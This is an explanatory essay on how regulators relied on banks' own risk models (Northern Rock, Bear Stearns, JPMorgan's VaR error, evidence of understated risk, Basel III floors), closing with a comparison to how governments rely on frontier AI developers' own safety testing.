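The Committee did limit how fast capital requirements could fall. For a bank using the foundation version, capital could not drop below 95 percent of the Basel I figure in 2007. For all IRB banks, the limit was 90 percent in 2008 and 80 percent in 2009. A bank that owned only the 100 billion of mortgages in the example would still have needed at least 3.2 billion of capital in 2009, however low its own risk estimates were. The Committee was prepared to keep these limits for longer if problems emerged. But it expected limits based on Basel I to become increasingly impractical, and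 thought supervisors should be free to set their own limits for individual banks.

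## Banks' own models at Northern Rock, Bear Stearns and JPMorgan

A bank's risk model can measure a risk wrongly, for example by putting borrowers' probability of default at 0.5 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. It can also leave a risk out. Even a mortgage model that predicts defaults perfectly does not measure the risk that the bank's own lenders will stop lending to it. Better data and stricter checks can correct a wrong measurement, but they do not address a risk that the model's designers left out.

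Northern Rock in Britain and Bear Stearns in the United States both met their capital requirements and then ran out of funding, which those requirements did not cover. At JPMorgan in 2012, a model meant to measure trading losses gave a figure that was far too low.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, converted from a customer-owned building society into a bank in 1997. Its assets grew from £15.8 billion at the end of that year to £101.0 billion at the end of 2006, and about 86 percent of them were residential mortgages. It got 72 percent of its funding from wholesale markets, meaning other financial institutions and investors, according to *Northern Rock fallout continues*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. Its mortgages ran for decades, but it had to renew much of its borrowing far sooner.

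On June 29, 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's bank regulator, approved Northern Rock's use of its own estimates under the IRB. On July 25, the bank announced an interim dividend about 30 percent higher than the previous year's. Adam Applegarth, its chief executive, later told members of parliament that the approval had lowered the risk weights on some assets, leaving surplus capital that the bank could return to shareholders. Part of that surplus was still a forecast, because Basel II's temporary limits let capital requirements fall only in steps until 2009.

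In August 2007 wholesale lenders pulled back, and Northern Rock could no longer raise enough money from them or by selling its mortgages to investors. It turned to the Bank of England for emergency support. News of this broke on the evening of September 13, and the next day depositors queued outside branches. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008), known as *The Run on the Rock*, describes this as the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The run lasted until September 17, when the government promised to guarantee the deposits.

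The dividend announcement is evidence that, seven weeks before the run, Northern Rock's directors thought the bank had more capital than it needed. The dividend itself did not cause the bank's failure. Property Week put its cost at £60 million, about 0.06 percent of the bank's assets, and Northern Rock cancelled it before the payment date.

Mortgage defaults did not cause the run either. The IRB formula has no input for how a bank funds itself, so Northern Rock's capital requirement would have been the same if depositors had supplied all its money. The bank did leave about 1,900 troubled mortgages out of its arrears figures, and in 2010 the FSA fined two former executives for the misreporting. But wholesale lenders did not know about the omission in August 2007, so it cannot explain why they stopped lending.

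*Reflections on Modern Bank Runs*, a case study of Northern Rock, attributes the bank's failure to high leverage combined with short-term borrowing from institutional investors. The FSA's approval of the bank's own models cannot have caused that leverage, because Northern Rock built it up under Basel I's fixed weights and got permission to use the models only eleven weeks before the run. But the approval did encourage the directors to pay out capital at a very bad time.

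Adopting Basel II may also have distracted the regulator. Mayes, in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, suggested that this work might have drawn attention away from more basic principles. *Banking Crisis*, a later Treasury Committee report, concluded that the Basel capital rules had arguably made the crisis worse by distracting leading experts. Both are cautious opinions, and the FSA's supervision of Northern Rock was already weak before it approved the bank's models. About eighteen months before the run, an FSA panel had put the bank under its lightest supervision and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008).

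The FSA's internal auditors reviewed how it had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. They found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about how changing markets threatened its business model (4NI, *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock*, 2008). Managers at the FSA had not properly checked the supervisors' work, and some key meetings had gone unrecorded. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, acknowledged that the supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (quoted in Langton, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, 2008).

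In its response to the audit, the FSA mainly blamed the bank's board for failing to create a durable funding model. The Treasury Committee also considered the directors the "principal authors" of the bank's difficulties, but added that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, told the committee that the consequences of the credit crunch had been nearly impossible to predict, though he admitted a gap in the regulator's stress tests (*FSA under fire over Northern Rock*). The committee also judged that the UK had flawed rules on bank liquidity, a bank's ability to pay its debts as they fall due, so even a more attentive supervisor would have lacked a good standard to hold Northern Rock to.

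### The SEC's programme for investment banks

Five large American investment banks had no regulator for their groups as a whole. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw only their broker-dealers, the units that trade securities for themselves and for customers. In 2004 it created the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme to close this gap.

Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley each agreed to let the SEC supervise its whole corporate group. In return, their broker-dealers could compute their capital with mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard capital rule. Each group also had to calculate a capital ratio under the Basel standards and keep it at 10 percent or more.

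Joining was voluntary, but the firms had strong reasons to do so. The model-based method gave them more favourable capital treatment. Under European Union rules, they also faced significant restrictions on their European business unless they could show that an American regulator supervised the whole group.

About 25 SEC staff worked on the programme. A team of three monitored each firm, mostly through periodic meetings and informal discussions. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that the SEC had approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them. SEC staff had also let the firms' internal auditors do critical checks of risk-management systems, although the programme's rule required outside auditors to do those checks.

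### Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns held a large concentration of mortgage-backed securities. In June 2007 two hedge funds that it managed collapsed because of losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people who do not meet the normal standards for income or credit history. In the week of March 10, 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash, and lenders stopped renewing even loans backed by collateral. On March 14 JPMorgan passed it emergency money from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and two days later agreed to buy the firm.

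Bear Stearns had met the programme's requirements throughout.

| Measure | Requirement | Bear Stearns before its collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | At least 10% | Above 10% |
| Cash and easily sold securities | $5 billion | $21 billion in early March 2008 |
| Total assets compared with capital | No limit | About 33 to 1 |

The SEC blacked out Bear Stearns's exact capital ratio in the published audit, and the auditors did not recalculate the figures the firm reported. Bear Stearns had assets worth 33 times its capital, so a fall of about 3 percent in their value would have wiped out the capital.

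The SEC had designed the programme's liquidity requirement so that a firm could survive a year without unsecured loans, but it wrongly assumed that lenders would still lend against good collateral. According to the SEC, no regulatory model used by commercial or investment banks had accounted for a complete loss of secured lending.

Bear Stearns had partly foreseen the danger. From November 2006 it worked on a more realistic plan, which included a 60-day cash-flow test that did not assume secured loans would always be available, and an effort to get lenders to commit money in advance. The plan may have helped in the summer of 2007, but it did not save the firm in 2008. The firm's test was more realistic than the SEC's requirement, so relying more on the firm's analysis would have improved the regulation in this case.

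Bear Stearns also measured some risks badly. Its VaR models did not account for the risk that investors would demand much higher yields on prime and near-prime mortgage securities that no government agency backed. The firm added house prices to its mortgage models only in late 2007. The inspector general's outside expert, finance professor Albert Kyle, thought the firm might also have held too little capital against loans to distressed hedge funds, one of which was its own.

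The firm's risk managers were poorly placed to correct these errors. They were understaffed and at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and the people who checked models sat at the same desk as the traders. The traders appear to have used their own models. Bear Stearns relied on VaR more for its reports to the SEC than to manage its own risks, which defeated the purpose of Basel II's use test.

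Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, described Bear Stearns as a well-capitalized firm that had suffered a crisis of confidence. Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division that ran the programme, blamed inadequate capital and the lack of limits on debt. The SEC Office of Inspector General thought a shortage of capital could have made lenders unwilling to lend, though it did not claim to know the cause. As evidence, it cited the bond market, where investors had recently bought a ten-year Bear Stearns bond paying 3.62 percentage points more than US government debt but by March 2008 wanted a premium of 4.6 points.

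If Pickard was right, Bear Stearns's measurement errors and its loss of funding were connected, since lenders may have left partly because they doubted the value of its assets. Better models would have shown the losses earlier, when the firm had more time to sell assets or raise capital. But if it had reported those losses late in 2007, the run might have started sooner.

### Whether voluntary supervision was the problem

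Cox announced the end of the programme on September 26, 2008, the day after the audit's date. He called it "fundamentally flawed from the beginning" because investment banks could opt in or out. He attributed the auditors' main findings to a gap in the law, which gave no agency specific authority to regulate the parent companies of large investment banks (SEC, 2008).

By then the SEC had almost no large investment banks left to supervise. JPMorgan owned Bear Stearns, Lehman had announced its bankruptcy, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

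The audit only partly supports Cox's explanation. The SEC had no power under the programme to force a firm to raise capital, but Kyle found no sign that its staff had even informally pressed Bear Stearns to do so before March 2008. The staff knew that the firm's mortgage holdings had exceeded its internal limits but made no effort to restrict them. Basel II encouraged supervisors to intervene early, but the staff acted as though they had no mandate to do so while the capital ratio stayed above 10 percent.

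The SEC also needed no new law to finish its inspections before approving the firms. Its staff defended their work by saying the entire banking sector had failed to foresee how far the housing market would fall. Compulsory supervision would not have been enough, since the FSA had full legal authority over Northern Rock and also failed to act on the bank's dependence on wholesale funding.

Northern Rock and Bear Stearns suggest that a satisfactory capital ratio can be falsely reassuring when a firm's main danger is losing its funding. Neither is good evidence that banks manipulate their models to hold less capital, though the case for that is stronger at JPMorgan.

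### JPMorgan's new VaR model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the portfolio's face value rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. By the end of 2012 it had lost at least $6.2 billion.

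In January 2012 the investment office's rising VaR pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. Meanwhile, the office hurried to finish a new model, which the bank's own Model Review Group approved on January 30. The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. The drop ended the breach and gave them room to take more risk.

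The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, knew about the breach from the bank's routine reports. The bank also told examiners that a new model would lower its measured risk, but the examiners did not ask why changing the model would lower it so sharply. Around the same time, the head of the investment office told the OCC that she planned to shrink the derivatives portfolio, but it kept growing. The subcommittee criticized the bank for giving the OCC incomplete information and the OCC for not investigating the information it received.

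JPMorgan's internal task force later found a simple error in the new model, which ran on spreadsheets that employees updated partly by hand. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead, which halved the result. For a rate that rose from 100 to 110 (invented figures), the two calculations give:

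intended: 10 / 105 ≈ 9.5%

spreadsheet: 10 / 210 ≈ 4.8%

The task force thought the error had probably lowered the VaR but did not say exactly how much of the fall it explained. The error looks like an accident, but the investment office wanted a lower figure, and the reviewers approved the model after limited testing.

Regularly comparing the model's estimates with actual results should have exposed an error this large quickly. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed a VaR set at half its correct level on about 12 percent of days instead of 1 percent. But this test depends on honest results, and from late January the traders understated their losses by choosing favourable prices from the range that dealers quoted. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. The mispricing is much clearer evidence of manipulation than the VaR model is.

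Even a correct VaR would have understated the risk, because the positions were so large that selling them would have moved prices against the traders. The investment office had no limit on the portfolio's size.

Other measures showed signs of trouble. The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. One estimate of how much the portfolio could lose in a year reached $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss, but the office's market-risk chief wrote that the figures looked like "garbage".

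JPMorgan withdrew the model in May 2012 and went back to the old one. The change raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses did not threaten the bank's survival, because it still had ample deposits and made a profit of $21.3 billion that year.

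## Evidence that banks understated risk, and the limits regulators set

JPMorgan's faulty VaR model was a single case, and the error may have been accidental. Researchers needed loan-by-loan estimates from many banks to test whether banks commonly understated risk to save capital. Regulators began collecting these estimates under Basel II. Studies of German and American loans found that banks tended to report lower risk where this saved them capital, although honest error may explain part of the difference. Regulators have since limited how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement.

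### Telling deliberate understatement from honest error

An estimate that turns out too low is, by itself, weak evidence that a bank manipulated its model. Suppose 100 banks use the same sound model, and each has data on a different set of 10,000 borrowers whose true chance of default is 0.1 percent. Each bank should see 10 defaults on average. By luck alone, about 95 percent of the banks would see between 4 and 17 defaults, and so report a PD between 0.04 and 0.17 percent. *Risk sensitivity and risk shifting in banking regulation*, a Bank of England paper by Hinterschweiger, Neumann and Saporta (2018), used a similar simulation to show that capital requirements would differ between banks even if nobody manipulated a model.

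Many banks can also underestimate risk at the same time through honest error, because their data may cover only a few ordinary years.

In *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2015), the economist Jean-Edouard Colliard proposed checking whether banks' risk estimates respond to their incentives. He argued that an honest bank's model should not become more optimistic because the bank is short of capital or because a rule has changed. Another check is to compare different banks' estimates for the same company, since its chance of default should be the same whichever bank estimates it. The interest a bank charges can also show whether it believed its own estimates.

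### German loans under two sets of rules

Germany's gradual introduction of Basel II allowed a comparison of this kind. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the credit register of the Bundesbank, the German central bank, which covers loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the IRB. These banks moved their loans to the IRB one portfolio at a time over several years, as supervisors approved each model. During the transition, they estimated PDs for loans under both methods, but only the PDs for IRB loans affected their capital requirements.

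| Average for the 45 banks, 2008 to 2012 | IRB loans | Loans still under the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate (PD) | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual default rate | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Risk weight under the IRB formula | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks predicted fewer defaults on the IRB loans than on the others, but more of the IRB loans defaulted. The predictions for IRB loans were too low in every year, through both the recession and the recovery. The predictions for the other loans were close in 2008 and somewhat too high afterwards.

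The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two or more of these banks. For the same company in the same year, PDs were 22 to 29 percent lower when the loan was under the IRB. For a typical loan, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement from 5.2 to about 6 percent of the unsecured amount.

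Banks understated risk more where doing so reduced their required capital more. The IRB formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in a low PD reduces required capital more than the same cut in a high one. Among the 25 percent of IRB loans with the lowest PDs, banks predicted that 0.06 percent would default within a year, but 0.53 percent did. When banks rated the same company in the same year, those with less capital also gave it lower PDs than better-capitalized banks did.

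Behn and colleagues calculated that if the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own PDs, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more, for the unsecured part of their IRB loans. This figure probably exaggerates how much the banks deliberately understated risk. The period included a severe recession, when even honest long-run estimates would have been too low. Sorting loans by reported PD also puts loans whose risk a bank had accidentally underestimated into the lowest group. The gap of 22 to 29 percent for the same company is better evidence of the rules' effect.

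The interest rates suggest that banks knew about the risk, because banks charged more on IRB loans, even to the same company in the same year, while telling supervisors that these loans were safer. But the register did not record interest, so the researchers inferred the rates from repayments and companies' accounts, for fewer than 12,000 of roughly 297,000 yearly observations. A higher rate can also reflect weaker competition or different loan terms.

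Part of the gap could arise even if no bank understated risk on purpose. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the bank whose model estimates the lowest risk may offer the best terms and win the loan. The loans a bank made would then be riskier than it predicted, even if its model was right on average across all the companies it assessed.

The timing of the errors fits this explanation. For IRB loans made in the year after the reform, PDs fell short of actual default rates in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than for IRB loans made in the year before it. Banks did not significantly lower the PDs of existing borrowers when they moved them to the IRB. Banks could also have produced this pattern by leaving unfavourable but subjective information out of their estimates for new loans, where a supervisor had no earlier PD to compare. Behn and colleagues think the interest rates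 count against a purely innocent explanation, but they do not accuse the banks of fraud.

Their study also suggests why supervisors missed the problem. Supervisors had hundreds of models to check and assessed them one at a time, so each check used far less data than the researchers had. They also did not see the interest rates on individual loans.

### American banks' estimates for the same borrowers

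In a syndicated loan, several banks each lend part of the money to one borrower. US regulators collect large banks' risk estimates for these loans. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared the estimates of 15 banks for 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. They measured each bank's estimated probability of default (PD) against the median estimate of the banks reporting on the same loan.

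Some banks' estimates of the probability of default were consistently below the median, and these banks tended to have the lowest capital ratios. Estimates from a low-capital and a high-capital bank could differ by as much as a percentage point, which could change risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third.

A bank that is less cautious than others might hold less capital and report lower PDs without intending to deceive. To test this, the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. A bank still reported lower PDs, relative to the others, when its own capital was low, which a constant lack of caution would not explain. The link was also stronger for privately held companies, about which outsiders know less, and for loans that made up more of the bank's portfolio. Among the banks that arranged the loans, low-capital banks' PDs did less to explain the interest rates charged,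 so these PDs appear to have been less informative as well as lower.

Some banks in the sample were still testing their models alongside the old rules, so their PDs did not yet affect their capital requirements. These banks had less to gain immediately from a low PD, though they may have wanted to get a favourable model approved.

The two studies also disagree about which loans banks understated most. Behn and colleagues found the largest understatement among the safest borrowers, where a small cut in PD saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found a stronger effect among riskier borrowers, where a bank needs a larger cut to save the same amount. Both teams interpreted their result as a sign of banks' incentives, but because that explanation can fit opposite results, neither tests it very hard. Colliard suggested that German and American supervisors might audit models differently, which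 could explain the disagreement. The finding about low-capital banks is firmer because it appears in both countries.

Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also studied syndicated loans, at nine large US banks. They found that the banks' PDs differed substantially, but only a few banks' PDs were systematically high or low. Much of the variation may therefore be honest disagreement.

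### Trading models and the test portfolios

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng counted VaR exceptions, as in the 1996 backtest, to look for understated risk in banks' trading models. They found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity fell. Market turmoil can both reduce a bank's capital and cause exceptions even when the bank has not understated its risk, so this evidence is harder to interpret than a comparison of two banks' estimates for the same borrower.

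Earlier studies that Colliard reviewed had found instead that banks' reported VaRs were often too high before the financial crisis. One suggested that banks were being careful because too many exceptions would raise their capital requirement. Basel II set no comparable automatic penalty for a loan model that predicted too few defaults.

In 2013 the Basel Committee published two studies in which it gave banks the same hypothetical trading portfolios and asked each bank to calculate the capital it would need. Hinterschweiger and colleagues report that in both studies, after adjustment for supervisors' multipliers, the most cautious bank's figure for the main diversified portfolio was 2.3 times the least cautious bank's.

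The second study found that the differences were larger for more complex trades. In a later exercise on lending, banks disagreed most about loans to governments and other banks, which rarely default and so provide little data.

The exercises measured how much banks' estimates differed, which alone does not show that banks were cheating or that their average estimate was too low. But such differences can make a banking system less safe. If half the banks hold too much capital and half too little, the average may look adequate even though the weaker half could fail.

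More sophisticated models do not necessarily solve this. Hinterschweiger and colleagues simulated a share whose risk on any day depended on the previous three days. With 10 years of data, a model that used only the previous day predicted the risk better than the correct three-day model, because the correct model had more numbers to estimate and too little data to do so. With 40 years of data, the correct model did best. Banks rarely have that much data, especially for borrowers that seldom default.

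### Signs that the models also helped

Hinterschweiger and colleagues also presented evidence that Basel II may have reduced banks' incentives to make riskier mortgage loans in the UK. Basel II's IRB approach requires more capital for riskier mortgages, whereas Basel I applied a single risk weight to ordinary home mortgages.

This is compatible with the German findings, because a bank can rank its borrowers correctly and still report PDs that are too low for all of them. The German IRB models were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not. After the reform, the banks that used them expanded lending most to companies with low PDs, as regulators had intended. But these were the loans whose risk the banks understated most, so the benefit was smaller than it appeared.

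The reform also favoured large banks, because small ones could not afford the models. Banks that adopted the IRB increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to those that did not.

### When a bank gains from an optimistic model

In Colliard's theory, a bank knows how risky its loans are, but its regulator does not. The bank has a fixed amount of capital, so a lower capital requirement lets it lend more. For example, a hypothetical bank with 5 billion in capital can lend 62.5 billion if it must hold capital equal to 8 percent of its lending. If it can reduce the requirement to 5 percent by using a more optimistic risk model, it can lend 100 billion.

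Shareholders keep the extra profit in good years, and deposit insurance covers part of the loss in a very bad one. But the bank's staff must persuade the supervisor to approve an optimistic model, and they may make worse decisions if they use it themselves. The bank chooses the optimistic model if the gain from extra lending outweighs these drawbacks.

The theory predicts more understatement when banks have little capital, loan demand is high, the loans are fairly safe, supervision is weak, or the formula reacts strongly to the bank's estimates. The German and American studies both support the prediction about low capital. Another study that Colliard cites found that banks switching to the IRB approach were more likely to improve their capital ratios where supervision was weaker. Several of these findings predate Colliard's paper, so they support the theory less than successful new predictions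 would.

Colliard's preferred remedy is to penalize banks that report low risk and then suffer abnormally high losses. Suppose high losses hit a safe bank in 1 year out of 100 and a risky bank in 1 year out of 10, and the penalty is 50 million (invented figures). The expected yearly cost of reporting low risk is:

safe bank: 1% × 50 million = 0.5 million

risky bank: 10% × 50 million = 5 million

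If reporting low risk saves either bank 3 million a year, only the safe bank will do it, so the regulator does not need to know in advance which bank is which. The backtest for trading models already works partly this way.

A penalty does not work on a bank that has already failed. Two loan models may give the same predictions for ordinary years and differ only about disasters. By the time a disaster shows which was right, the bank that used the optimistic one may be unable to pay. In *Rational blinders*, an ECB working paper, Colliard (2014) therefore suggested rescuing failing banks that had honestly reported high risk, but not those that had reported low risk. Governments may reasonably reject this, because investors are less careful when they expect a rescue. The alternative is to set capital requirements high enough for a bank to survive the loss and pay the penalty, but this also limits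 lending by banks that really are safe.

If regulators cannot use penalties at all, Colliard recommends making capital requirements less sensitive to banks' estimates, so that an optimistic model reduces a bank's requirement by less. The journal version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* also studies audits by supervisors, which discourage banks from understating risk but cost money.

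Colliard ranks a leverage ratio below these options. It restrains banks that would otherwise use very optimistic models, but it also makes the safest banks lend less, which raises interest rates on loans. Riskier banks that the leverage ratio does not yet constrain then earn more from each extra loan, so they have a stronger reason to understate their risk. The same argument applies to other floors on capital requirements.

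This result is theoretical, and its importance depends on how many banks the limit affects and how much interest rates rise. It also assumes that banks choose their models strategically. Colliard accepts that a leverage ratio may be a good solution if banks instead make honest errors, and the evidence suggests that regulators face both problems.

### Limits on the models

Regulators adopted several limits despite such objections. Most belong to Basel III, the reforms the Basel Committee made after the financial crisis and completed in December 2017.

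The **leverage ratio** requires a bank's core capital to be at least 3 percent of its total exposure, with no risk weights, so no risk model can lower the requirement. A bank with 100 billion of mortgages therefore needs about 3 billion of core capital, even if the IRB formula gives a much lower figure.

Some evidence suggests that a leverage ratio measures risk better than a risk-weighted capital ratio at large banks. Haldane and Madouros compared about 100 large global banks at the end of 2006, as summarized by Hinterschweiger and colleagues. Banks that later failed or needed rescuing had leverage ratios about 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors, but the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Among some 8,500 mostly small US banks, however, the risk-weighted ratio was the better measure.

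One possible reason is that US banks already had to meet a leverage ratio and had responded by buying riskier assets. The comparison also does not directly test the IRB, since most large international banks still calculated their ratios with Basel I weights for loans.

**Minimum values for the estimates.** Under Basel II, a bank could not use a PD below 0.03 percent for most loans. The 2017 reforms raised this to 0.05 percent and set minimum LGDs, such as 25 percent for unsecured loans to companies. These limits prevent the most extreme estimates, but banks can still understate risk substantially. In the safest quarter of the German loans, the average reported PD was 0.06 percent, which is above the new minimum, but the actual default rate was almost nine times as high.

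Banks may no longer use their own LGD estimates for loans to large companies and other banks, though they can still estimate PDs. They must use the standard method for shares. These restrictions address the shortage of data that arises because large companies and banks seldom default.

**An output floor.** Once the floor fully applies, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. Take again the 100 billion of mortgages, with an IRB risk weight of about 16 percent and a standard weight of 35 percent:

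IRB: 100 billion × 16% = 16 billion

floor: 72.5% × 100 billion × 35% ≈ 25.4 billion

At 8 percent, the capital requirement rises from about 1.25 billion to 2.03 billion. The requirement would have been almost the same if the bank had used a PD of 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent. The example uses Basel II's standard weight, whereas Basel III varies the weight with the loan-to-value ratio. The floor applies to the bank as a whole, so high estimates for some loans can offset low estimates for others. For a bank that owned only these mortgages, the leverage ratio would still require more capital than the floor.

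European supervisors also re-examined the models. In 2017 the ECB, which had taken over supervision of the euro area's largest banks, began a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff, according to Behn and colleagues. The ECB reported in 2021 that the review had increased banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, banks would need about €22 billion more capital. The increase suggests that the original approvals had been too lenient, but it does not show why the estimates were low. A bank would have had to correct its model whether it had understated risk deliberately or had lacked data and added too small a safety margin.

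### Whether floors punish good models

Banks whose loans really are safe object that a floor applies regardless of their better measurement of risk. A floor can also bring back Basel I's incentive to choose the riskier of two loans that require the same capital. The behaviour of small US banks under a leverage ratio suggests this concern is realistic.

Hinterschweiger and colleagues answer that a bank should face several requirements at once. If a bank constrained by the leverage ratio moves into riskier loans, it will eventually reach its risk-weighted requirement. A bank that uses an optimistic model to lower its risk weights will reach the leverage ratio or the output floor. Each rule limits the main way of exploiting the other, but a bank can still take more risk until it reaches the next limit.

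The objection also assumes that regulators can tell which models are accurate, but they often cannot for loans that rarely default. A floor may require a safe bank to hold more capital than it needs, but without one a riskier competitor could claim to be just as safe, and decades might pass before its losses proved the claim wrong. The case against a floor is stronger where banks have data on many defaults, as with consumer loans, because supervisors can check those estimates more quickly.

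Governments have adopted the 2017 reforms at different speeds. Behn and colleagues noted in 2021 that major jurisdictions had yet to implement them and that bank lobby groups were pushing back. The EU's version took effect in January 2025 with an output floor of 50 percent, scheduled to rise to 72.5 percent in 2030. That same month, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, postponed its version by a year, to January 1, 2027.

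The United States already had a stricter floor for its largest banks. The Collins Amendment, part of a 2010 law, bars them from using their own models to reduce risk-based capital requirements below the standard method's figure. In July 2023 US regulators proposed to stop letting large banks use their own models of loan losses to calculate capital requirements. Large banks campaigned against the wider package, which would have raised their requirements. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced that regulators would rewrite it.

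## Where governments rely on AI developers' own safety tests

A company in the United States, Britain or the European Union can release a new general-purpose AI model without government permission, whereas a bank needs permission to use its own risk models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run most of the safety tests themselves and decide what to do about the results.

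Oversight of frontier AI models is still nearly all self-assessment, in which a firm tests its own product without acting for a regulator. Governments have added reporting duties, voluntary testing by government specialists and, in the EU, powers to intervene once a model is on the market. No American, British or EU law requires an official to find that a frontier model is safe before its release, so officials have no such finding to delegate, whereas the FAA does.

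The main arrangements compare as follows in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who runs the test | Who sets the pass mark | What the government sees | What it can refuse or penalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | Developer, sometimes with outside testers | Developer | Whatever the developer publishes | Nothing, unless a law makes the framework binding |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government staff, by agreement | No pass mark for release | Models before and after release, often with safeguards removed | Nothing |
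| US executive order of June 2026 | Government staff, if the developer opts in | NSA director sets a classified threshold, but not for release | Models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff, by agreement | No pass mark for release | Models that developers share | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Developer, though the Commission can run its own tests | Mostly the developer, under general legal duties | Documents and reports, and the model on request | Can seek a model's withdrawal and impose fines |
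| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Published framework, incident reports and risk summaries | Fines, but no power to stop a release |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Developer | Developer | Published framework and incident reports | Fines, but no power to stop a release |
| White House accord | Developer and an auditor it hires | The companies | Nothing by right | Nothing |

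### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow a similar plan. The developer lists abilities that could cause enormous harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. For each, it describes a capability threshold, the level at which it promises stronger safeguards. It then tests its models and judges whether they have reached the threshold.

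The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up new routes to such harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

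A threshold of this kind differs from an aviation safety standard because a model that reaches it can still go on sale if the developer considers its safeguards good enough. The developer also has far more freedom than Boeing, which had to work with failure rates set by regulators, or a bank, which had to work with a formula set by regulators. A frontier developer writes the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result, and can revise the threshold later.

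Developers bring in outsiders to test particular models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists tests by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, which look for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. But the paper found little evidence that anyone outside the companies checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Outside checks also largely miss the models that a developer uses internally before release.

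Developers also have a lot of control over tests done by outsiders. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outsiders who get confidential access usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what gets published. Many of the co-authors work for organizations that assess AI systems or promote auditing, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they include people from METR and Apollo Research, who have first-hand experience of these contracts.

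### Testing by the US and British governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's main civilian tester of AI models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five companies.

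CAISI examines whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because testing a model that refuses dangerous requests may not reveal what it could do if someone got around the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part.

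CAISI's staff can test the model themselves, which gives them one advantage over the FAA engineers who depended on Boeing's documents about MCAS. But the developer can end the testing arrangement, and CAISI cannot delay a release if it finds problems.

CAISI's position is also insecure. It has no permanent basis in law, and Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic. A testing body needs people with experience of the technology, and most of them got it at the companies being tested. The FAA faced the same difficulty with Boeing.

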